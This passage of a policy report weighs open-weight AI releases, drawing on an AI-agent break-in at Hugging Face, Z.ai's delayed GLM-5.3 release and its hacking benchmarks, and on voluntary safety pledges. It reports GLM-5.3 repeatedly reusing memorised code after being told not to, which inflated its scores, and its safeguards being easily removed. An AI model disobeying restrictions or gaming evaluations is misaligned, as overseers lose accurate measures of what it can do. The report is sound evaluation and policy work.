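So prior approval would probably have been enough for the log analysis, and the episode is better evidence for keeping a backup that nobody else controls. That is a good reason to value GLM-5.2, but it doesn't mean developers should publish every stronger model. If people judge a release by the risk it adds to what is already public, they should judge its defensive benefit the same way. GLM-5.2 was already available, and it was good enough to investigate an attack by models that OpenAI says have state-of-the-art hacking abilities. *US Leadership on Open-Weight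 Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a UK AISI estimate that leading open models are four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. A defender looking for new flaws may need a stronger model, particularly if that gap remains, and the case for publishing one would have to rest on such tasks.

### Do defenders patch as fast as attackers exploit?

Giving attackers and defenders the same model improves security overall only if defenders gain more from it. Neither the July letter nor the alliance's launch statement includes data on whether defenders patch flaws faster than attackers exploit them.

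The break-in suggests that AI speeds up some parts of defence much more than others. Hugging Face's monitoring, which also uses language models, detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 sped up the analysis. Yet the recovered log of the attacker's actions covers about four and a half days, including a weekend. Hugging Face has since improved its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests that slow alerts were part of the problem, and a model that refused fewer requests would not have fixed them.

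The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says that Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure because it couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence. The agents had reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a widely available tool for storing software packages. Its maker, JFrog, had fixed the flaw by late July, according to Forlini, but attackers can still exploit it at any customer that hasn't installed the fix.

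Defenders do have some advantages, since they can search their own source code before releasing it and have internal records that outsiders lack. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, claimed the open-weight Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on. But British and American government testers found Kimi K3 willing to help with offensive hacking too, so its lack of refusals could help attackers as well as defenders.

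If defenders are slower than attackers, they need a head start, which a staged release can give them but immediate publication of the weights can't. The signatories' argument that defenders need capable models therefore supports giving defenders early access at least as well as it supports immediate public release.

### Research, privacy and competition

Other arguments for open weights don't depend on the break-in. One is that some safety research is impossible without them. Che, Casper and colleagues, for example, needed the weights of Meta's Llama 3 8B, not just access to a chatbot, to apply their unlearning methods and to discover that tampering could bring the hazardous knowledge back.

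This finding came from a fairly small model, so it doesn't show that researchers need public copies of the most capable ones. Some questions require large models, such as how the safety gap grows with model size. Developers could give vetted researchers access to the weights of their strongest models instead of publishing them. However, developers would then choose who looks for problems, and might be less willing to give access to their harshest critics.

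Privacy also matters outside incident response. The law firm Mishcon de Reya says open models are important for analysing sensitive data and for regulated work. People who handle such data may have a duty to keep it away from third parties, and they don't usually need a frontier model. Privacy is therefore a strong argument for having good open models, but a weak one for publishing a model with unusual hacking or biology skills.

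The competition argument for open weights is mostly about price and choice. Cybernews reports that the online bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%. Closed developers also have a reason to charge less when their customers can leave.

### Concentrated power

The July signatories also warn that relying on a few closed models gives a few providers control of critical technology and creates single points of failure. A company that controls the only capable models can decide who may use them and for what, and a government that can pressure the company gains some of the same power. The June dispute is a small example. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, believes that government restrictions on open models currently threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

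Open weights spread the ability to use and adapt a model much more widely than the ability to build one. Only a few companies can afford to train models near the frontier, and if they stop publishing weights, everyone else will have only older models that gradually fall behind. Running the largest models also takes expensive chips, so the owners of those chips keep a good deal of influence.

Public weights protect people from a company or government that would unfairly cut off their access, but they also prevent anyone from cutting off a terrorist group. The strength of the argument for open weights depends on which of these seems more likely and more harmful, and the answer may differ between a model that writes ordinary software and one that could help someone make a pathogen.

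### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the July letter within days in a post on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weights models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for security, because those likely to carry out cyber or biological attacks are seldom legitimate American businesses.

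His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second worry is misuse, and he thinks open-weight models may carry more of that risk than closed ones.

Amodei proposes three measures:

- **Chips:** stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
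- **Distillation:** deter industrial-scale operations that train new models on the outputs of American ones.
- **Testing:** require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt weaker ones. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks.

He agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and increase competition in at least some uses, but he disputes that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence could take years. This example is stronger than anything in the Hugging Face case because vaccinating a population takes longer than repairing a company's servers, which can be done in weeks.

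Both sides support testing, so they disagree largely about what should happen before there is evidence of harm. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that a company can recall, but thousands of people may have copied an open-weights model before any harm is demonstrated, and by then the most effective chance to act would have passed. Amodei would rather settle the question by testing models before release.

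His proposal leaves out what should happen when an open model fails. A company that hosts a closed model could respond by adding filters and monitoring users, but a company that has released its weights can't enforce either. If regulators required safeguards that survive retraining, then with current methods they might approve a model for hosted use and forbid the release of its weights. Above some level of capability, this would amount to a ban on open weights, even though the rule applied equally to everyone. That could be the right result for a model that makes biological attacks much easier, but supporters of open weights have reason to ask what that level would be and who would set it.

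Amodei also says that testing would have to be global, and include China, to be effective. Otherwise, American developers would face limits that Chinese developers could ignore, and dangerous weights would still be available to download. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because it is also in China's interest.

### Who gains from each position

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would benefit if customers had fewer free alternatives. Amodei acknowledges that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he says this has never been his goal. The measures he does support would also hold back some of Anthropic's Chinese competitors. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* argued that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stood to gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI and Google then signed the letter,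 so commercial interest alone doesn't predict each company's position well.

NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run open models, and in September it confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models, and it supplied the story the alliance now uses. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, gained as well. CNA reports that the company's shares rose nearly nine-fold between January and the week after the disclosure, although most of the causes were unrelated to the break-in.

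These interests are a reason to check the claims, and some are much easier to check than others. OpenAI, whose models caused the incident, confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies made contact. Nobody has offered comparable evidence that releasing stronger weights would help defenders more than attackers.

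## Z.ai's GLM-5.3: a delayed release of a model with strong hacking skills

On August 14, 2026, three weeks after the July letter, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to the model Hugging Face had used to investigate its break-in. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners would evaluate the model first. Z.ai published the weights on August 28. CAISI published an assessment of the model's hacking abilities on September 17, and Anthropic published one on September 29.

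Staging the release was unusual for an open-weight developer. Casper and colleagues had surveyed ten model families and found no mention of staged release in any of them. Z.ai's announcement, which traeai quotes, acknowledged that the model's abilities "create clear dual-use risks", meaning they help attackers as well as defenders.

Z.ai delayed only the weights. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, customers could use the model from launch through Z.ai's coding products and API. An attacker could therefore have opened an account on August 14, but Z.ai could see the requests and close the account, and it can do neither with a downloaded copy.

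### A stronger hacker from the same base model

In its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai attributes every improvement over GLM-5.2 to post-training, in which a developer trains an existing base model on tasks and feedback. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai put the model into a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces and rewarded it for completing tasks there. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its staff could build, so AI agents built some of them. A separate grader agent checked that each task was solvable and scored the model's attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

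Z.ai describes the hacking ability as "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But the DeepLearning.AI article says Z.ai added training tasks that rewarded the model for finding security flaws. The model unexpectedly also became much better at exploiting them.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June 16, so everyone who had downloaded them already had the starting point for GLM-5.3. In its worst-case study of gpt-oss, OpenAI had found that extra training barely improved the model's hacking skills. But Z.ai's extra training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on an exploitation benchmark, and the company announced the result within two months of releasing GLM-5.2. Few attackers could match Z.ai's training software and computing power, though some governments could. Z.ai's result suggests that a fine-tuning test in the last weeks before a release may greatly underestimate what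 a well-funded group could later do with the same weights.

### What Z.ai published

The model card gives scores on 16 benchmarks, three of which measure hacking. The table shows the hacking scores for GLM-5.3 and some of the models Z.ai compared it with.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding flaws in source code and triggering them | 84.5% | 77.2% | 80.0% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
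| ExploitBench: building an attack from a known flaw | 54.4% | 24.4% | 32.2% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in two hours, out of 869 | 105 | 29 | 36 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

The first row produced most of the headlines. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 outperformed both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, though other reports attribute the Fable score to Mythos 5. But Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 only once on CyberGym's 1,507 tasks. If the other scores also come from single runs, the standard error of the difference between two of them is about 1.3 points, so a lead of 0.7 points is too small to show that one model is better. The differences are much clearer on the exploitation tests, where GLM-5.3 is well ahead of its predecessor and well behind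 the best closed models.

The ExploitGym time limits favour fast models. Z.ai adjusted the limits for each model's writing speed, which is 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 can write about 828,000 tokens in two hours, which would take Kimi K3 almost six. Comparing GLM-5.3's two-hour result with Kimi K3's six-hour result cuts GLM-5.3's lead from 69 tasks to 35, so speed accounts for about half of the lead. Speed still makes a model more useful to an attacker, but it is a different advantage from knowing more about hacking.

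Z.ai published fairly detailed test settings. It ran GLM-5.3 on all three hacking benchmarks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and reported the tool's version, sampling settings, reasoning effort and time limits. To stop the model from looking up answers, it removed the version history from the CyberGym projects and blocked all websites except a few needed to install software. It also reported where it had changed other benchmarks' cheating checks because the originals had rejected valid work. An outsider with the tasks and enough hardware could make a good attempt at reproducing these scores, although the card includes no raw logs.

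#### The vulnerability ledger

Z.ai also published a ledger of flaws its model had helped find in real software, which no other developer in these cases had done. My Big Plunge reports 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, after experts had reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Z.ai rated 1,097 as medium or high severity. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names Tsinghua University, Nankai University and Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Tencent Xuanwu Lab as partners in the work.

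At launch, Z.ai had publicly disclosed only 53 of the flaws, or about 2%. It kept the rest under embargo while it notified the affected projects. This is the responsible way to handle unfixed flaws, but it meant outsiders could initially check only a small share of the total.

The ledger could also show how much the two-week delay achieved. The other 2,383 flaws were still under embargo on August 14, and two weeks later anyone could download a model that had helped find them. As the embargoes end, outsiders can check when each project fixed its flaw. If most of the serious flaws were still unfixed on August 28, then by its own evidence Z.ai released the weights too early. Waiting until projects had fixed a stated share of the serious flaws would have made more sense than waiting a fixed number of days.

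#### The licence and the missing results

Z.ai had not announced a licence for GLM-5.3 at launch. It had released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence, and it used the same licence for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model with 320 billion parameters. The full model has 753 billion parameters, and its Hugging Face page shows about 410,000 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions.

The model card includes no results from the two weeks of safety testing and no tests of retrained copies. It also does not describe any result that would have made Z.ai extend the delay or cancel the release. For technical details, it refers readers to a report on GLM-5, an earlier model. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the training data specific to GLM-5.3 and the model's knowledge cutoff as undisclosed. Without the cutoff, outsiders can't easily tell which published flaws might have been in its training data.

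Two weeks was too short to filter the training data and retrain the base model, which was already public as part of GLM-5.2. Z.ai had time to add refusals, but Anthropic later found the model's safeguards easy to bypass or remove.

### Why 54% and 12% can both be right

ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In each, the model receives a known flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack. Z.ai reports a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that when Anthropic ran the same benchmark, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2%.

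The two figures measure different things. Z.ai reported average coverage, which gives partial credit. An attacker usually gains control of a program in steps, and each ExploitBench task tracks several capabilities the model might achieve along the way. Z.ai ran three "revisions" of each task, counted a capability if GLM-5.3 achieved it in any of them, and averaged the results over the 41 tasks. Anthropic counted only attempts that reached the final step, and counted each attempt separately.

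If each task had ten capabilities, a model that achieved only the first five every time would have 50% coverage without ever completing an exploit. Kimi K3 comes close to this. Its coverage in Z.ai's table is 32.2%, but when the American and British government institutes tested it in July, it did not achieve arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, on any of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3 could therefore score 54.4% without being able to break into Chrome half the time, so the 12.2% figure doesn't mean that Z.ai exaggerated.

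Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, completed 56 of 410 attempts, or 13.7%, which is 1.5 points more than GLM-5.3. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of that difference would be

√(0.122 × 0.878 ÷ 410 + 0.137 × 0.863 ÷ 410) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error, so the test doesn't show that either model is better.

But the attempts are not independent. Anthropic presumably tried each of the 41 tasks ten times to get 410 attempts, and attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together because some flaws are much easier to exploit than others. In the extreme case where all ten attempts at each task had the same outcome, each model would have only 41 independent results, and the standard error would be about 7.4 points. Comparing the models task by task could reduce this uncertainty if they faced the same tasks,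 but that requires the results for each task.

The results also don't show that the models are equally good. Even with the smaller standard error, they are compatible with Mythos Preview succeeding about six percentage points more often, which would mean about 50% more exploits.

Mythos Preview also dates from April, and closed models have improved since. In the July tests, the most capable closed models averaged 20 arbitrary code executions on the 41 tasks. GLM-5.3's success rate in Anthropic's test is equivalent to about five executions on the same number of tasks. The size of that gap is uncertain because the testers may have used different settings, but the newest closed models also lead by more than 20 points in Z.ai's own coverage scores.

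However, CAISI notes that it tested the American closed models in July with their system-level safeguards off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal can't normally get the full ability of GPT-5.6 Sol without finding a way past its filters. The strongest model that an attacker can use without restriction may therefore be an open one, even if it ranks well below the frontier in a laboratory comparison.

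### Real software and simulated networks

Anthropic also had researchers use GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws in real software, inside isolated test environments. In one session, the model found several flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. In another test, the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash built an exploit from a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known flaw. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

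These results are more realistic than a benchmark score, and the cost is strikingly low. But they mainly show what skilled researchers can do with the model. A novice might not know which software to examine or when the model has gone wrong. On Anthropic's private test of taking control of compiled programs, GLM-5.3 succeeded on four of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Four successes are too few to measure the improvement precisely.

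The security research company Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could carry out longer attacks by itself. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, moving between machines in a simulated network and writing its own tools. Irregular called this the strongest result it had recorded for an open-weight model. The model refused none of the tasks. It is still far behind the leading closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate, slightly different assessment.

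#### What the model remembered

The "cheating" in Pogorelec's headline does not undermine the three completed scenarios, because it happened in separate tests where Irregular inserted flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model drew on code it remembered from training, although sometimes only to support a finding it had already made.

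This broke no rules in that test, but it probably made the model look better at finding flaws than it is. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what the testers changed. That doesn't help with a real flaw that nobody has noticed, because the memorized version contains the flaw too. Cutting off internet access doesn't solve the problem, as Irregular points out, so Z.ai's precautions on CyberGym would not have prevented it. Irregular has seen closed models do the same thing.

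In further tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory. The model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach the right answer. A grader that checked only the answers would have missed this. Defenders therefore have reason to test how well the model follows restrictions before giving it access to important systems.

### How far to trust the evaluators

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), Anthropic's account of its tests, concludes that the release significantly increases what malicious people can do, though it accepts that defenders can benefit too. Anthropic has a commercial interest in closed models, and its findings support its decision to restrict Mythos Preview. OpenAI has a similar interest. Its president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state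 of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape".

The main finding doesn't depend on either company. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the model's hacking skills, Irregular reached a similar conclusion with different tests, and CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Anyone with enough hardware can also repeat Anthropic's 410 attempts with GLM-5.3, though they can't easily repeat the comparison with Mythos Preview because Anthropic decides who may use that model.

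DeepLearning.AI's article suggested in August that the alarm about open models might exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's failure to complete any ExploitBench task. That failure was reasonable evidence about Kimi K3, but it did not generalize to GLM-5.3, which completed 50 attempts in Anthropic's result a month later.

Z.ai did not immediately respond when a reporter asked for comment on Irregular's findings, according to The Straits Times.

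CAISI published its findings 20 days after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. It had taken about as long with GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on June 16 and CAISI finished assessing on July 8. Three weeks is much faster than the eight months CAISI took with DeepSeek's R1, but the public could already download all three models before CAISI finished. The partners who had GLM-5.3 before August 28 were the only testers who could have changed Z.ai's mind about the release, and the card doesn't report what they found about the model's safety.

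### Do closed models give defenders a head start?

GLM-5.3 is a good test of one of the main arguments for keeping the most capable models closed. Under this argument, the developer of a strong new model first gives it to trusted defenders, who use it to find and fix flaws in important software. By the time anyone can download an equally capable model, attackers should have fewer flaws left to exploit. Anthropic says partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted release of Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

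The argument depends partly on how long defenders have to prepare. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this period "preparation time" and estimates it by counting the months between the release of a new open model and that of the earliest closed model that performed about as well.

UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short hacking tasks and a smaller number of simulated networks. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On one network, which requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because there were fewer networks and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long task.

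Others have used different methods. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a Lyptus Research study that rated 291 tasks by how long they take human experts. For general ability, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* covers an estimate that Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

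| Estimate | Ability | Open models | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, reported by The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, by Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, reported by The Decoder | Hacking | Open models generally | About 5.7 months |
| Mozilla, reported by Tom's Hardware | General | Open models up to September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
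| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | General | Open models generally | About 4 months |
| Raschka | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro, in December 2026 | 93 days |

CAISI and Epoch AI seem to disagree about how far GLM-5.3 trails closed models, but they may have counted from different dates. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from the August launch, gives April, when Mythos Preview appeared. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on October 23 that the best open model scored about the same as the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago". If they counted from the launch, those closed models date from January or February, before what UK AISI describes as one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. If they counted from October, the models date from late March to late April, which is close to CAISI's answer. Anthropic's ExploitBench result also matches GLM-5.3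 with a model from April.

The general estimates are shorter than most of the hacking estimates, so they shouldn't be used to judge how long security teams have. Raschka's estimates also vary a lot between models. On the same day, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

#### Is the lead shrinking?

UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so defenders now appear to have less time to prepare. AISI warned that its results couldn't show whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 completed about as many exploits as Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test, which is partial evidence that they can.

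Mozilla's figures also suggest that the gap between open and closed models is narrowing. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within about a year and a half. This extrapolation is very uncertain, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy for open models.

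The estimates don't account well for cost. UK AISI calculated that a long attempt at one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with a fixed budget can make more attempts with an open model, which partly offsets its lower skill. UK AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it did not try to maximize their performance.

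Hardware requirements, however, put an attacker who wants to run everything privately on modest equipment further behind than the table suggests. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for serving it. On a general index, the best open model trails the closed leader by three points, but the best one that fits on a single server trails it by about ten. Many attackers could rent the hardware instead, although the rental company might notice them.

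#### Who gets the time, and what they do with it

Four to seven months is useful to an organisation that has the closed model. Others benefit only if someone else finds the flaws in the software they use and they install the fixes. A company outside Project Glasswing, for example, could not use Mythos Preview to search its private code. GLM-5.3 may have been the first model of similar strength that such a company could use freely, and attackers got it on the same day.

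Finding a flaw also doesn't fix it, and publishing a fix can put users at risk, because open-source developers often make the fix public in the code before users receive the update. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each. A head start helps with flaws that users have patched by the time the open model arrives, but not with flaws that defenders find later, because each new fix gives attackers another clue. For those later flaws, the time between publishing a fix and users installing it matters more than the lag between models.

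This limits the head-start argument but doesn't refute it, because every flaw that users patched between April and August was one fewer for people with GLM-5.3 to exploit. The argument would be stronger with figures on how many of Glasswing's 10,000 vulnerabilities had working fixes, and how many users had installed them, before the weights came out.

#### Benefits to defenders

The clearest defensive benefit from GLM-5.3 is the discovery of the 2,436 flaws in Z.ai's ledger. If the figures are accurate, finding them contributed substantially to the security of widely used software, and some had gone unnoticed for about 40 years. But Z.ai and its partners found them all before the weights were public, so the ledger shows the value of giving capable models to defenders, which a developer can do without publishing the weights.

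Security companies also have reasons to want the weights. In *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini explain why their company, Hacktron, tests open models for its own defensive work. They worry about government restrictions on closed models, and that developers may add hidden safeguards that make a model worse at security tasks. They used the same harness to test whether each of eight models could find 15 flaws in a small web application. The fixes for those flaws appeared after the models' stated training cutoffs, so the models should not have seen them. They concluded that open models are still slightly behind the best closed ones.

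Hacktron sells the harness used in this test, and a result on one small application is weak evidence about larger targets such as browsers. But if the gap is narrow on ordinary web software, many defenders can already do useful work with open models, and attackers can use the same models to search the same kind of software for flaws. Security researchers warned of this when GLM-5.2 came out in June, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

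## Voluntary pledges, published tools and legal duties compared

Z.ai chose to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, and it can choose differently with its next model. A developer can make such choices more predictable by promising publicly how it will test and release its models. Governments can make some of those steps compulsory, but so far they have relied heavily on developers' promises.

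### What companies have promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the companies agreed to test their models internally and with outsiders, share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and reward people who report flaws. They also agreed to help users recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models can and can't do, study risks to society, and support work on large social problems.

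Meta, OpenAI and NVIDIA signed. Ai2, DeepSeek and Z.ai did not, and Thinking Machines did not exist yet.

The pledge's wording excluded many open releases, even from companies that signed it. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any then available, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could therefore release a strong open model a few months behind the frontier without the pledge applying. The September version covered models more powerful than any the company itself had produced. It would still not cover a model like Muse Glimmer, which is weaker than Meta's own Muse Spark.

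Companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The UK government's list of signatories includes several open-weight developers. Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the first 16, and NVIDIA and MiniMax joined later. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are not on the list.

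The Seoul pledge is stronger than the 2023 one because it includes a condition for stopping, but each company sets its own thresholds. The pledge also doesn't guarantee that outsiders can see how a company applied those thresholds. Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight series without publicly assessing it against Meta's own framework, which didn't commit the company to publishing such an assessment.

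On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed another pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor might see what the public can't, such as the thresholds OpenAI says it set before testing gpt-oss. But the accord is voluntary, and none of the Chinese companies that publish many of the strongest open models signed it.

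### How far companies kept the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues examined what the 16 companies that signed the 2023 commitments had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

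The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 points, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Meta scored 66.7%, IBM 53.3% and NVIDIA 50.0%. Apple, which signed a year later than most, came last with 13.3%.

These figures depend a good deal on judgement. The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 pairs, or 75.6%. If each had awarded points at random to about 53% of the pairs, they would have agreed about half the time (0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 0.50). Their agreement beyond chance was therefore about (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague commitments, such as the promise to "advance privacy". A difference of a few points between two companies means little, but the gap between OpenAI and Apple is too large for scorer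 disagreement to explain.

Companies did worst on protecting their weights, averaging 17%. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual companies' scores fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, including Meta, NVIDIA and IBM. The commitment covers unreleased weights, so it matters even for companies that give weights away. A developer that wants to finish testing or give defenders early access before releasing its weights has to prevent a leak like the one that cut short Stable Diffusion's staged release.

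The companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their testing had covered every area of risk named in the commitments. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they had commercial reasons to do.

A company may have done more than it disclosed, since only the public reporting commitment required it to publish anything. Some scores are also too high. The average for labelling AI-generated sound and images was 92.2%, partly because companies whose models produce neither got the points automatically.

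The study can't show how much the pledge changed what companies did. The seven original signatories scored 69.0% on average, compared with 44.6% for those that joined in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, its higher scores may partly reflect what those companies would have done anyway.

### Companies can rewrite their promises

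Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A reasonable argument for the change is that one company's pause may delay a dangerous capability by only a few months if rivals carry on. But a pledge to pause matters most in a close race, because a company that is far ahead can wait more easily.

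Open-weight developers can revise their policies as easily as Anthropic, which keeps its models' weights private. Meta did so in April 2026, when it relaxed its rule against releasing high-risk models. A company that relaxes its rules for hosted models can later tighten them for all users, but any weights it published under the relaxed rules stay public.

Governments also withdraw their own policies. President Biden's 2023 executive order set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments remained in place, although the White House had never created a way to monitor them.

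### What published tools add

Wang and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a company had skipped a step or had not written about it. Published tools remove some of this doubt because outsiders can run the tests themselves. For example, Gensyn repeated Ai2's tests, and other researchers extended one of Meta's hacking tests and undermined Meta's conclusion from it.

Neither Ai2 nor Meta had to approve this work. Outsiders can also keep using a published test after the developer loses interest, and nobody can quietly change their downloaded copies.

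However, publishing a test doesn't oblige the developer to act on the results. According to Stein-Perlman, Meta kept its method even after that rerun. Most of the published tests also have no pass mark, so a developer can release them without deciding what score would make the model too dangerous to publish.

A published tool can let outsiders check when a voluntary pledge applies. In its current framework, Meta promises to run harder tests on models that reach a certain score on Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. Outsiders can run Cybench to see whether a model has reached that score, but Meta can still change the promise.

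Publishing tools with one model also doesn't commit a developer to publishing them with the next. Meta published benchmarks and filters for Llama but listed neither with Muse Glimmer. Other companies don't have to match a developer that does more. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra safety testing, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks of its release without presenting comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have judged their models safe, but without a common standard, the public has to rely on their judgment.

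### What European and Chinese rules require

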